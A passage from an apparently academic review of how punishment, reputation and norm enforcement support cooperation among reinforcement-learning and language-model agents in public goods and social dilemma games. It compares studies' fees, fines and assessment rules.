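The experiments described earlier provide only rough substitutes. In the noisy games of Fudenberg and colleagues, the 9 to 12 percent of choices left unexplained include deliberate changes, and those games involved direct reciprocity. Participants in the study by Okada and colleagues seldom checked whom an action had affected, so missing context may be far more common than the 10 percent of missed observations in the simulations. However, a person who skips the context still sees the action.

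Until better measurements exist, a modeller should vary the error rates over a wide range, such as 0.1 to 10 percent, and test private as well as public opinions. An experiment could measure agreement directly by asking several observers to rate the same players after watching the same interactions. Their ratings would give estimates of h and h_G, and with these a modeller could test an action rule's stability in Murase and Hilbe's model without knowing the separate error rates.

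## Reinforcement learners that punish

In the evolutionary models described earlier, an agent starts with a complete strategy, such as contributing and punishing free riders, and imitation determines whether that strategy spreads. A reinforcement learner has to discover punishment by trial and error. Punishing others reduces its reward immediately, while any benefit comes later, goes to the whole group and depends on what the other agents are learning in the meantime.

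### Why learners give up on punishment

Suppose three contributors and one free rider play the standard public goods game. The free rider is a Q-learner with α = 0.1 that considers only the current round (γ = 0). It estimates a payoff of 44 tokens for contributing nothing and 32 for contributing everything. One contributor punishes the free rider, paying 2 tokens to remove 6 of its tokens. The free rider's estimate for contributing nothing falls only from 44 to 43.4, so it continues to free ride, and the punisher has lost 2 tokens for no visible gain.

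If all three contributors pay 2 tokens every round to fine the free rider, the free rider's estimate drops below 32 after eleven rounds. Each contributor has then spent 22 tokens, which it recovers within three rounds once the free rider starts contributing, because it earns 8 more per round. To learn this, an agent has to connect the fees with a gain that arrives much later. A Q-table that records only the others' last contributions can't do this well, because its state is the same in all eleven rounds. An agent that left the fining to others would also gain the 8 tokens per round, without paying the fees. If the other contributors learn to free ride in the meantime, the gain may never arrive.

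### Three ways to program a fine

In a matrix game, where a payoff table defines every outcome, punishment is one more move. If an agent chooses it, the program deducts reward from both the punisher and its target. Punishing takes no skill, so this version isolates the decision to punish.

In a grid world, punishment is usually a beam that one agent fires at another. The agent has to notice an offence, move into range and aim, which takes time it could spend collecting rewards. Most of these games are sequential social dilemmas, which *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) introduced. *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) formally describes a sequential social dilemma as a game whose state changes over time, combined with two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. A policy is a rule for acting in every situation, so cooperation here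 means a pattern of behaviour, such as leaving enough apples for the trees to recover.

To check that a game is a dilemma, researchers compare the average rewards of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperating co-players, as in *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games. The usual conditions are:

- Agents earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.
- A cooperator earns more when all the others cooperate than when none of them do.
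- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few co-players cooperate, when many do, or in both cases.

A designer can also write a fixed penalty into the reward, so that defectors automatically lose points. No agent decides whether to punish or gives up reward to do it, so second-order free riding can't arise. This is a reasonable model of a system whose operator can detect and penalize free riding. It can't explain why agents would punish each other, because it leaves out the second-order problem.

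### Punishment as a separate decision

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) let agents learn whether to punish in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used five deep Q-network agents, which estimate Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. Each agent had separate networks for playing the game, punishing and, in some conditions, choosing a partner. Each experiment had 20 runs of 2,000 episodes, and pairs played ten rounds per episode.

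After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player from another pair (third-party punishment) or both, depending on the condition. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. Agents who punished a defector also received a bonus of 7 points in one version and 12 in the other.

| Target's last move | Punisher's net reward, bonus of 7 | Punisher's net reward, bonus of 12 | Target's loss |
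|---|---|---|---|
| Defected | −3 | +2 | 3 |
| Cooperated | −10 | −10 | 3 |

Each agent also had a public reputation, which rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator. In the conditions with partner selection, each agent saw everyone's reputation and chose a partner, who couldn't refuse.

With the smaller bonus, agents never learned to punish and every population ended up defecting, even with partner selection. A good reputation was not enough to make up for the net loss of 3 points from punishing. Cooperation emerged in every condition when the bonus was larger. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that partner selection and reputation can't solve the second-order free-rider problem for learning agents, but they tested this with only one size of net loss.

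How agents learned depended on the type of punishment. Under direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators frequently, which discouraged cooperation. After about 140 episodes, they began to learn that punishing defectors was profitable. By about episode 350, they had also learned not to punish cooperators, and cooperation began to rise quickly. As defectors became rare, punishment nearly disappeared, and cooperation settled at a slightly lower level than in the other conditions.

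Under third-party punishment, cooperation rose earlier and reached a higher level, but some agents continued to punish cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors disappeared before all the agents had learned whom to punish. Combining direct and third-party punishment produced the fastest and highest cooperation but the lowest total reward, because agents with both types had twice as many chances to punish cooperators. With the larger bonus, punishing a cooperator lowers the group's total by 13 points, compared with 1 point for punishing a defector. Direct punishment with partner selection produced the highest total reward.

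The punisher receives 12 points but the target loses only 3, so most of the bonus has to come from outside the group. Dasgupta and Musolesi's comparison of the bonus to a rule that lets punishers take an offender's property therefore only partly fits. Their results apply best to a system whose operator rewards agents for enforcing its rules and can tell defectors from cooperators.

### Cooperators that punish automatically

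In Zhao and colleagues' model, ten thousand Q-learners on a square grid play their four neighbours and learn only whether to cooperate, not whether to punish. The program makes each cooperator punish its defecting neighbours with a probability of 20 percent. For each defector punished, the cooperator pays a fee c and the defector pays a fine p. An agent can avoid the fees only by defecting, so no agent can cooperate and leave the punishing to others.

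Without punishment, 47 percent of agents cooperated. When the fee was low, cooperation increased gradually with the fine. When the fee was high, almost everyone defected until the fine reached a threshold, where cooperation jumped to a high level. At a fee of c = 0.4, cooperation died out when the fine p was 0.62 or less and recovered when p was 0.63 or more, so the threshold was e ≈ 1.6. Just below the threshold, punishment was much worse than no punishment, because the fees discouraged cooperation more than the fines discouraged defection.

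Clusters of cooperators matter because a defector's expected fines depend on how many of its neighbours cooperate. Defecting gains an agent 0.1 per neighbour, or 0.4 per round. A defector surrounded by four cooperators expects to lose 0.8p in fines, so p = 0.5 cancels the gain. If only two of the four neighbours cooperate, the defector expects to lose 0.4p, and an agent that cooperates instead also expects to pay 0.16 in fees, so the fine has to reach 1.4 to remove the advantage of defecting. In a random starting population, punishment is therefore too weak in most neighbourhoods, and cooperation initially declines.

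Cooperation can recover if some clusters of cooperators survive. The Q-learners learned to favour cooperation when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood, including themselves, had cooperated, and defection otherwise, so clusters could grow along their edges. At p = 1 and c = 0.525, some runs with identical settings ended in widespread cooperation and others in almost complete defection. The outcome also depended on history, as the population followed one path when Zhao and colleagues raised the fee and another when they lowered it again.

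A modeller who starts every run from the same random mixture could mistake one of two possible outcomes for the only one. Running each setting from both mostly cooperative and mostly defecting populations would show whether the outcome depends on the starting population.

### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, present a method called APC that adjusts fines to the offence and to the offender's response. It works in four steps:

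1. **Detecting defection.** Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would reduce its own reward most. The network assigns a probability to each action, with higher probabilities for more harmful ones. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. Once training is complete, the network stays fixed.
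2. **Setting the size of the fine.** The agent divides the observed action's probability by that of the most harmful action. The result is a weight w, which is 1 for the worst possible offence. Actions that don't count as defection get a weight of 0.
3. **Setting the probability.** The agent divides its experience into periods of equal length. Punishment counts as ineffective in a period if the other agent defected about as often as before or more often, unless defection was already rare. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of ineffective periods. If punishment failed in three periods out of four, for example, the probability falls to 0.25.
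4. **Applying the fine.** The punisher pays w · c and the target loses w · δ. Both amounts enter the rewards from which the agents learn how to play the game.

In a public goods game where agents could contribute all, some or none of an endowment of 1, fines were weighted 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 for 0.1, 0.70 for 0.2 and 0 for the full endowment. Even a small increase in contribution therefore lowered the fine, much as in the targeting functions fitted to human data.

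However, the detector measures harm to the observer, and an action can be harmful without being unfair. If the observer is a free rider, the detector would probably flag an agent that withholds help from the free rider.

Tang and colleagues also prove that agents learn to cooperate in a simple public goods game with five players, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3. If every other agent fines a free rider, contributing beats free riding when

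0.6 − 1 + 4δ > 0

so any fine above 0.1 should be enough. The fee doesn't appear in the condition because an agent expects to pay it whether or not it contributes. In simulations, the agents cooperated fully at δ = 0.3 for every fee up to 1.4. At δ = 0.2, they did so only for fees up to 0.4.

A fee of 1.4 with a fine of 0.3 gives e ≈ 0.2. Scaled to the gain from free riding, this is like each contributor in the standard laboratory game paying 42 tokens to remove 9, when a contributor in a group with one free rider has only 24. APC works at this ratio because its agents learn only how to play, while a programmed rule controls whether they punish, so they can't decline to punish because of the fee. The rule reduces fines that don't work, but it never lets an agent leave effective punishment to others.

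Tang and colleagues tested APC in four grid games:

- In the Coin Game, two agents earn 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2.
- In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow costs one agent 4 points and gives all four agents 6.
- In the stag hunt, at least two agents have to cooperate to catch a stag, which is worth 10 shared points, while one agent can catch a hare worth 1.
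- In the foraging game, some of the 12 agents can collect forbidden berries worth 4 points, which permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries from 3 points to 1.

The fee equalled the fine in all four games, so e was 1. APC matched or beat every other method in total game reward, averaged over five runs. In the Coin Game, it was the fastest to stop agents from taking each other's coins. D3C, in which agents learn to share rewards, also stopped this, but more slowly. LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, only partly succeeded. In the foraging game, only APC stopped agents from taking the forbidden berries.

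Tang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by replacing the trained detector with an untrained one and, separately, by fixing the probability of punishing defectors at 1.

| Total game reward | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Always punishes defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

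Detecting defection was essential, but adjusting the probability made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. The adjustment did matter against opponents programmed to always defect, where APC agents learned to save the fees.

The rewards in the table exclude fees and fines. This makes little difference once punishment is rare, but it omits what agents lost while punishment was still common. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because most of them had to learn when to use a punishment action, while APC agents punished from the start.

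### A penalty without a punisher

In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the penalty into the reward. Their 40,000 agents occupy a grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group's project, and the program multiplies the contributions by r and shares them equally among the group. Each agent learns with a neural network that receives information about its neighbours' behaviour. Under what Yang and colleagues call unbalanced punishment, a defector loses p for every cooperating neighbour, but punishing doesn't reduce the cooperators' own rewards.

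Without the penalty, the agents began to cooperate only at r = 5.0. In groups of five, a contributor gets back the whole contribution at that value, so there is no longer a dilemma. With p = 0.5, the threshold fell to 4.3.

A short calculation explains much of this. An agent saves 5 − r by defecting in all five groups, but loses 2p if half of its four neighbours cooperate, so the gain disappears at r = 5 − 2p. This predicts thresholds of 4.8, 4.4 and 4.0 for penalties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, compared with 4.9, 4.5 and 4.3 in the simulations. The prediction is less accurate for larger penalties. At p = 1.1, the results became erratic, with full cooperation at r = 3.0 and none at r = 3.1.

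At r = 4.3 and p = 0.5, all agents using Yang and colleagues' method learned to cooperate within about 20 training steps. Cooperation settled at about 68 percent under imitation and 45 percent under Q-learning. But Yang and colleagues describe the penalty only as part of their method, so this comparison doesn't show which learning method responds best to the same penalty. Their network ended in complete defection without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused most of the improvement.

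### Learning to enforce a norm

Researchers have separately studied how agents learn which behaviour to punish. This work began with an argument about silly rules, which forbid harmless behaviour. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) used simulations to show that such rules can make groups more robust. Each time someone breaks or follows a silly rule, the others learn whether the group still enforces its rules, including the important ones.

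In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had groups of eight reinforcement learners collect berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous and, 100 steps after being collected, reduced the value of every later berry to 1 point. The delay made it hard to work out which berry was responsible, and agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poisonous colour.

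In another condition, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others, which could fire a punishing beam at it. Firing at any agent took 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target had broken the taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third condition added a "silly rule" against eating one harmless berry.

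Agents consistently stopped hitting innocent agents first, then became better at hitting offenders, and finally learned to avoid the forbidden berries. They learned to comply last because breaking a taboo brings no social penalty until others can punish it reliably.

The silly rule gave agents more practice. Populations with both rules ate less poison and were less likely to relapse into punishing innocent agents. They also earned significantly more reward in the middle of training, but this advantage disappeared by the end, possibly because enforcing a pointless rule reduces their reward. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, although not consistently. A later version of the work, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow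 rules in general.

Köster and colleagues supplied the rules, the visible marks and a net reward for correct punishment, so their agents only had to learn how to enforce the rules. Berries also grew back quickly, so individual and group interests did not conflict, as Dasgupta and Musolesi point out.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents work out the rules themselves. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a beam, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. The whole group receives a record of each choice and of what the deciding agent could see. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour, and has a built-in motivation to punish whatever the group punishes.

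Agents that learn from each other which behaviour to punish create a bandwagon effect. If several agents happen to punish the same behaviour early in training, others learn to punish it too, and avoiding it becomes worthwhile. In two collective action problems, groups of these agents developed norms that reduced free riding and increased rewards. But the process can reinforce any early pattern, so a group may settle on a norm that is worse than the alternatives.

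Tang and colleagues found an extreme case when they included a method based on group consensus in their comparison. In the two-player Coin Game, both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. The method rewarded them for agreeing on what to punish, and they could earn that reward by punishing everything, without a useful rule.

More recent work tests whether a newcomer can learn an existing group's norm. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent enters a simulated place such as a café, where 5 to 9 others follow a hidden, arbitrary rule about matters such as queueing or seating. Anyone who breaks it gets a red mark. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. Seven language models were tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the best succeeded in 55.3 percent of test episodes. The models sometimes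 learned from their own violations but made little use of other agents' behaviour and sanctions, the information that Vinitsky and colleagues built their agents to use. Further training helped only slightly. Because the program issues the marks at no cost to anyone, *NormGym* measures compliance but not enforcement.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents enforce a norm by reporting each other for breaking it. In the simplest version, any reported agent is removed from the game and earns nothing more. The agents compete for a limited total reward, so they could report agents that did nothing wrong out of rivalry, which is also one possible motive for antisocial punishment in people.

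### How the fines compare with laboratory values

The table converts the fees and fines above to e so they can be compared with the usual laboratory range of 1 to 4. A dash in the e column means that punishing is free or profitable (a negative fee).

| System | Fee | Fine | e | Can agents learn not to punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, smaller bonus, defector | 3 | 3 | 1 | yes |
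| Dasgupta and Musolesi, larger bonus, defector | −2 | 3 | – | yes |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, cooperator | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues, at the threshold | 0.4 | 0.63 | 1.6 | only by defecting |
| Tang and colleagues, grid games | 0.4 to 2.1 | same as fee | 1 | no |
| Yang and colleagues | 0 | 0.5 per cooperating neighbour | – | nobody chooses |
| Köster and colleagues, offender | −15 | 35 | – | yes |
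| Köster and colleagues, innocent agent | 20 | 35 | 1.75 | yes |

The same e can lead to opposite results. At e = 1, Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents stopped punishing and defected, while APC agents cooperated because they had no choice about paying. Human participants in the London experiment fell in between, punishing but too little to keep contributions up.

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) gives another reason to report the fee and the fine separately. In its model, the fee alone determines how far punishers' payoffs fall below those of other cooperators, while the fine directly affects the group's welfare.

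Agents in these systems learned to avoid punishing when they could choose freely and punishment carried a net cost. The main exception is the inequity-averse agents described earlier, whose beam had an e of 50. None of the systems in the table tests whether ordinary reward-maximising agents would learn to pay for punishment at e = 3. Some newer environments use that ratio. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), a study of how language-model agents design rules, punishing costs 1 token and removes 3. A direct test with reinforcement learners would use the same ratio, scale the fee and the fine to the gain from free riding, let agents buy several punishment points at once, and give no bonus for punishing.

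## Learning agents that use reputations

Learners that use reputations can refuse help instead of punishing, which many of the agents in the last section avoided because it reduced their own payoff. But a reputation is only a label, and agents have to learn how to use it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, point out two coordination problems, since agents have to agree on what the labels mean and on which behaviour earns which label.

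### Agreeing on what a label means

Anastassacos and colleagues trained ten Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 percent random moves. In each episode, the agents had 200 random encounters, in which they decided simultaneously whether to donate to each other. A central observer used stern judging to label every player 1 or 0, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Each agent learned from its own payoffs how to treat partners with each label.

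Either label can serve as the good one in this game. If everyone helps partners labelled 1 and refuses those labelled 0, stern judging gives everyone a 1. If everyone does the reverse, stern judging assigns a 0 for both actions, so everyone is labelled 0 and still cooperates. Either convention sustains cooperation, but a population that contains both splits into two groups that refuse to help each other.

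The learners rarely settled on either one. At b/c = 10, they achieved about 40 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. At b/c = 5, they did barely better than under an ineffective assessment rule, although an evolutionary model with ten agents and stern judging predicts 70 to 75 percent. The learners had come to ignore the labels and always defect.

A short calculation shows why. Cooperating with a good partner costs c, and the good label it earns is worth b only if the next partner is a discriminator, who helps good players and refuses bad ones. If x is the share of discriminators among the possible partners, cooperating pays when

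x · b > c

which means that x has to exceed c/b. As with direct reciprocity, random starting moves leave x close to zero, so all the agents learn to defect. The threshold is 20 percent at b/c = 5 but only 10 percent at b/c = 10, which is probably why some cooperation appeared there by chance.

The same threshold fits the results Anastassacos and colleagues got when they replaced some learners with fixed discriminators, at b/c = 5. One fixed agent in a population of ten made no difference. With two, the remaining learners reliably became discriminators themselves, and average payoffs in typical runs rose from near 0 to about 3.75 out of a possible 4. Each learner has nine possible partners, so one fixed agent makes up 11 percent of them and two make up 22 percent. Populations of other sizes also needed about 20 percent. By the same calculation, a game with b/c = 2 would need half the population.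 The fixed agents also determined what the labels meant, since no learner adopted the reverse convention.

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried a method they call introspection, in which each agent's reward is a weighted average of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself. (The printed formula puts the weight α on the actual payoff, but the results make sense only if α is the weight on the imagined one.) The copy has the same label as the agent, so the extra reward encourages agents to help partners who share their label, whichever label that is.

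With introspection alone, cooperation never exceeded 75 percent. At a weight of 0.6, 45 percent of agents learned to help partners labelled 1, 37.5 percent learned to help those labelled 0, and 12.5 percent always defected. If every population had contained this mixture, only about 40 percent of moves would have been cooperative, so most populations probably settled on one convention or the other. Introspection gave agents a reason to cooperate, but chance determined what the labels meant. Adding 5 percent fixed discriminators raised cooperation to at least 90 percent.

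### Agreeing on how to assign it

In a harder version, a randomly chosen agent judged both players after each encounter. Agents had to learn how to assign labels as well as how to use them, and received no reward for judging. Without help, they learned to defect. Even when half the population were fixed discriminators, the learners cooperated with each other only 30 percent of the time.

When 50 percent of agents were fixed discriminators and the introspection weight was 0.6, cooperation reached 80 percent. About 75 percent of agents judged others by image scoring, and 20 percent labelled everyone bad. Image scoring gives agents no incentive to discriminate, but half the population could not stop discriminating, so this is weak evidence that image scoring would last if all agents were free to learn.

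### Settings that help learners

Later results are more encouraging for learners under a central assessment rule. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results from a project on adding reputations to Markov games, in which the players' moves change the situation they face next. A population of 500 Q-learners reached cooperation under stern judging and simple standing, without fixed agents or extra rewards. The population collapsed into defection under image scoring, shunning and a rule that labels everyone bad.

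Cooperation spread rapidly once enough agents discriminated by reputation, and stern judging required fewer such agents than simple standing did. The learning algorithm affected whether a population reached that threshold. Random variation in the updates helped, as did learning rates that depended on how often an agent had tried a move in a given situation.

Chiva Gil also emphasises that his agents see their own reputation as well as their partner's. This matters because Q-learning values a move partly by the situation that follows it. If that situation includes the agent's own reputation, helping a good partner leads to a situation with higher values in the Q-table, but if it includes only the next partner's reputation, the agent's move has almost no effect on it. Anastassacos and colleagues describe their agents as seeing only the partner's reputation, which may explain part of the difference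 in results.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Q-learners also observe both labels, but they see the partner's label only with probability q and otherwise assume it is good. Among discriminators, the condition for cooperation given earlier, γ > c/b, then becomes γq > c/b. Anastassacos and colleagues used γ = 0.99, far above the 0.2 required at b/c = 5, so heavy discounting of the future does not explain why their learners failed.

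Learning is also harder when agents don't meet the same partners again. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) tested its learning method with three agents, each of which met every other agent only once in each role per episode. Results were 0 to 21 percentage points lower than with repeated meetings, and the drop was largest under the simple standing norm. Part of the drop came from having about a third as many interactions to learn from. Three agents are too few to show how the method would perform in a large population.

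Reputation can also affect how agents learn. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation determines how much weight a learner gives to different sources of information. This promotes cooperation without rewarding it directly, but the designer decides how reputation changes the weights.

### Insiders and outsiders

A population can cooperate and still treat some of its members badly. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, split agents into a 90 percent majority and a 10 percent minority. Observers could use one assessment rule when donor and recipient belonged to the same group and another when they didn't, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 combined rules. Donors could also take group membership into account. Smit and Santos measured cooperation as the share of interactions in which the donor helped, and fairness as the average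 payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

These two measures can differ sharply. Under some rules that judge insiders and outsiders differently, it is stable for majority members to help only each other and for minority members to help nobody. If the majority makes up 90 percent of the population and there are no errors, donors help in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of interactions, but the minority earns nothing, so fairness is zero. Using the same rule for both groups produces high fairness but doesn't guarantee cooperation, because a population where everyone defects is also perfectly fair.

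The rules that supported the highest levels of cooperation and fairness used either stern judging or simple standing within groups, and either of the two between groups. A rule can therefore treat insiders and outsiders differently and still support fair cooperation.

Overall cooperation depends less on how observers judge interactions between groups than on how they judge those within groups. Observers who used stern judging or simple standing within groups could use shunning or image scoring between groups with little loss of cooperation. This is partly because 82 percent of random interactions take place within a group. Minority members, however, meet outsiders 90 percent of the time, so their reputations depend mostly on the rule for judging interactions between groups. A designer who checks only the overall cooperation rate could miss a rule that harms minority members.

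The majority also has more influence over the outcome. If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority doesn't stop the majority from cooperating.

Smit and Santos then trained 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, for 250,000 interactions. The simulations matched the evolutionary analysis best under stern judging and its close variants, where the learners reached nearly the predicted cooperation and fairness at b/c = 10. Under some other rules that the analysis had identified as stable, the learners fell short on cooperation, fairness or both. At lower values of b/c, even stern judging worked reliably only if enough agents started out as discriminators.

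Both approaches therefore show that the same outcomes can last, including universal defection, but they give different results for how often a population reaches the good ones. Stability analysis can narrow down the list of rules, but a designer still has to test the remaining rules with the learning algorithm the agents will use.

Smit and Santos also made learning easier. Whenever an agent received help, the program credited the benefit to the agent's most recent decision as a donor, so agents didn't have to discover that earlier help can bring later rewards.

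### Artificial agents in a human population

A designer could also place artificial agents among people as fixed discriminators. Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population of 100 with public reputations. The simulated people could always help, never help or discriminate, and they imitated higher earners, while each artificial agent kept one of these strategies permanently.

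At b/c = 2, cooperation was low without artificial agents. When about 5 percent of the population were artificial discriminators, cooperation became almost universal under stern judging and simple standing. At b/c = 1.1, this took about 15 percent. (The paper prints these figures as 0.05% and 0.15%, which would be less than one agent in 100.) Artificial agents that always helped were exploited and barely changed how people behaved. Cooperation collapsed, even when b/c was high, if a small share of the population were artificial agents that never helped.

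For the Q-learners, the threshold at b/c = 2 would be 50 percent, ten times as high. One reason for the difference is that people in this model can copy the artificial agents, which never change strategy. If four of eight discriminators are artificial, others can copy any of the eight, but only the four human ones can switch to defection. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying artificial agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, so the agents also have an effect by changing each strategy's payoff.

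People's bias towards the artificial agents also affected the results. Cooperation rose, even under shunning, when people always considered the artificial discriminators good. If people always considered them bad, a few discriminators still increased cooperation, but larger numbers reduced it.

*Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) describes a punishment dilemma that arises when opinions about reputation are private. A donor who refuses to help a recipient they consider bad risks a bad reputation with any observer who considers that recipient good. Without artificial agents, cooperation in the model was close to zero under every reputation rule except image scoring, where it stayed below 65 percent.

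One study added a single artificial agent, which could represent a chatbot that everyone uses, and varied τ, the probability that a person interacts with it instead of another person. People judged the agent only by whether it helped, following evidence that humans judge machines by their actions and other humans by their intentions. An agent that helped people with good reputations and refused those with bad ones raised cooperation under all four rules for assigning reputations. A low τ was enough under image scoring and simple standing, but under stern judging and shunning cooperation jumped only once τ reached a higher value.

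Under stern judging, people's private opinions don't distinguish helpers from defectors, so the artificial agent has to provide the whole incentive to help. Someone who always helps gives up c per donation and gains at most τb from the agent's selective help, so τ must exceed c/b, or a third of all interactions when b/c = 3. The 5 percent in the earlier model isn't comparable because it is a share of the population, and a single widely used system could account for a large share of interactions.

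The artificial agent raised cooperation by treating helpers and defectors differently. Disagreement in people's opinions fell under simple standing and stern judging but rose under shunning. At b/c = 3 under simple standing, the population changed from all defectors to mostly people who always helped, with some discriminators. People had left most of the discriminating to the artificial agent, so removing it could expose them to defectors again.

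Neither model includes data from human participants, so the thresholds are predictions about imitators. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) study indirect reciprocity between children and robots in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*.

### Learning which rule to promote

An artificial agent could also influence a population by choosing the rule for assessing its members. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) trained an agent to do this in a simulated population of 100 imitators, with b/c = 10 and public reputations. At each step, the agent saw a sample of interactions and chose one of the 16 second-order assessment rules, after which one member of the population could change strategy. The agent's reward was the population's cooperation rate.

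The main difficulty is that the agent sees actions but not strategies. A refusal could come from a defector or from a discriminator facing a bad recipient, and the best rule may depend on how common each is. With one observation per step, the agent did about as well as if it had chosen rules at random. Cooperation generally rose as the sample grew to 1,000 observations, though not steadily. Training on several simulated populations in parallel also helped, because a single population often got stuck near universal defection and gave the agent little new experience.

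Even with many observations, the agent produced less cooperation than using image scoring or stern judging throughout. Payoffs and error rates stayed constant in these simulations, which favours a good fixed rule. An adaptive agent might be more useful if conditions changed, but this work in progress doesn't test that. The agent also failed to improve cooperation in populations consisting mostly of people who always helped and people who never did. This makes sense, because a rule can affect behaviour only if somebody responds to reputations.

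Another limitation is that the training reward is based on the true cooperation rate of the whole population, which the simulation can calculate even when the agent sees only one interaction. An operator with equally limited information about a real population would have to estimate that reward.

### A model tested against human groups

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared reinforcement learners with people in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Human groups cooperated when members could identify each other and track reputations, but failed when they were anonymous. Learners with a built-in motivation based on reputation showed the same difference. They also learned to take turns cleaning, as the human groups did, instead of dividing up the territory.

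The designers built a concern for reputation into the agents, which then learned to take turns. The match is therefore good evidence that such a motive can produce human-like coordination, but it doesn't show where the motive comes from. People who valued a good reputation only for the help it brings might also cooperate more when others could identify them. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern, but apparently from the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

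### How much the designer supplies

The systems that use good and bad labels differ in how much agents have to discover for themselves:

| System | Who chooses the assessment rule | Other support from the designer | What agents learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues, central judge | designer | fixed discriminators, introspection or both | whom to help |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, agents as judges | learners | 50% fixed discriminators and introspection | whom to help and how to judge |
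| Chiva Gil | designer | agents see their own reputation | whom to help |
| Smit and Santos | designer | benefits credited to the last donor decision | whom to help, by reputation and group |
| Pires and Santos, public reputations | designer | artificial agents and three ready-made strategies | which strategy to copy |
| Pires and Santos, private opinions | designer | an artificial agent and three ready-made strategies | which strategy to copy |
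| Pires and colleagues, rule-setting agent | central learner | true cooperation rate as reward | which rule to promote |

There is fairly good evidence that learners can use a reputation system designed by someone else, especially under stern judging, but much weaker evidence that they can create one. Only one of these populations learned its own assessment rule, and half of its members were fixed discriminators. Chiva Gil plans to replace the central judge with agents that exchange messages about each other's behaviour. Those agents would also have to learn whom to believe, since some messages could be mistaken or dishonest.

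## Language models as players, punishers and judges

Agents built on language models can exchange messages about each other's behaviour and play any game that a modeller can describe in a prompt, without an action rule or millions of practice rounds. But they lack the parameters that modellers use to control behaviour in the other kinds of agent.

### Putting a game into words

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play the standard four-player public goods game. The prompt gave the rules and, from round two, everyone's earlier contributions and the agent's own earnings. The agent had to end its reply with a number, and if the program couldn't find one in a reply about punishment, it recorded zero.

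That program does not specify how the agent should treat a free rider. This depends on the prompt and on the model's training, first on large amounts of text and then on following instructions. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 contributed more in round one than base versions, which only continue a text. Instruction tuning had a larger effect on the opening contribution than any other setting Teo varied.

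A modeller can describe a trait in the prompt, but a description works less predictably than a numerical parameter. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to every agent's profile and compared each run with a matched run without it. In a public goods game with four language models, different wordings of inequity aversion could push the outcome in opposite directions. Moving the same sentence elsewhere in the profile could change its effect. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, by contrast, a higher β always makes an agent more willing to give up its lead.

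### Choosing whether to allow punishment

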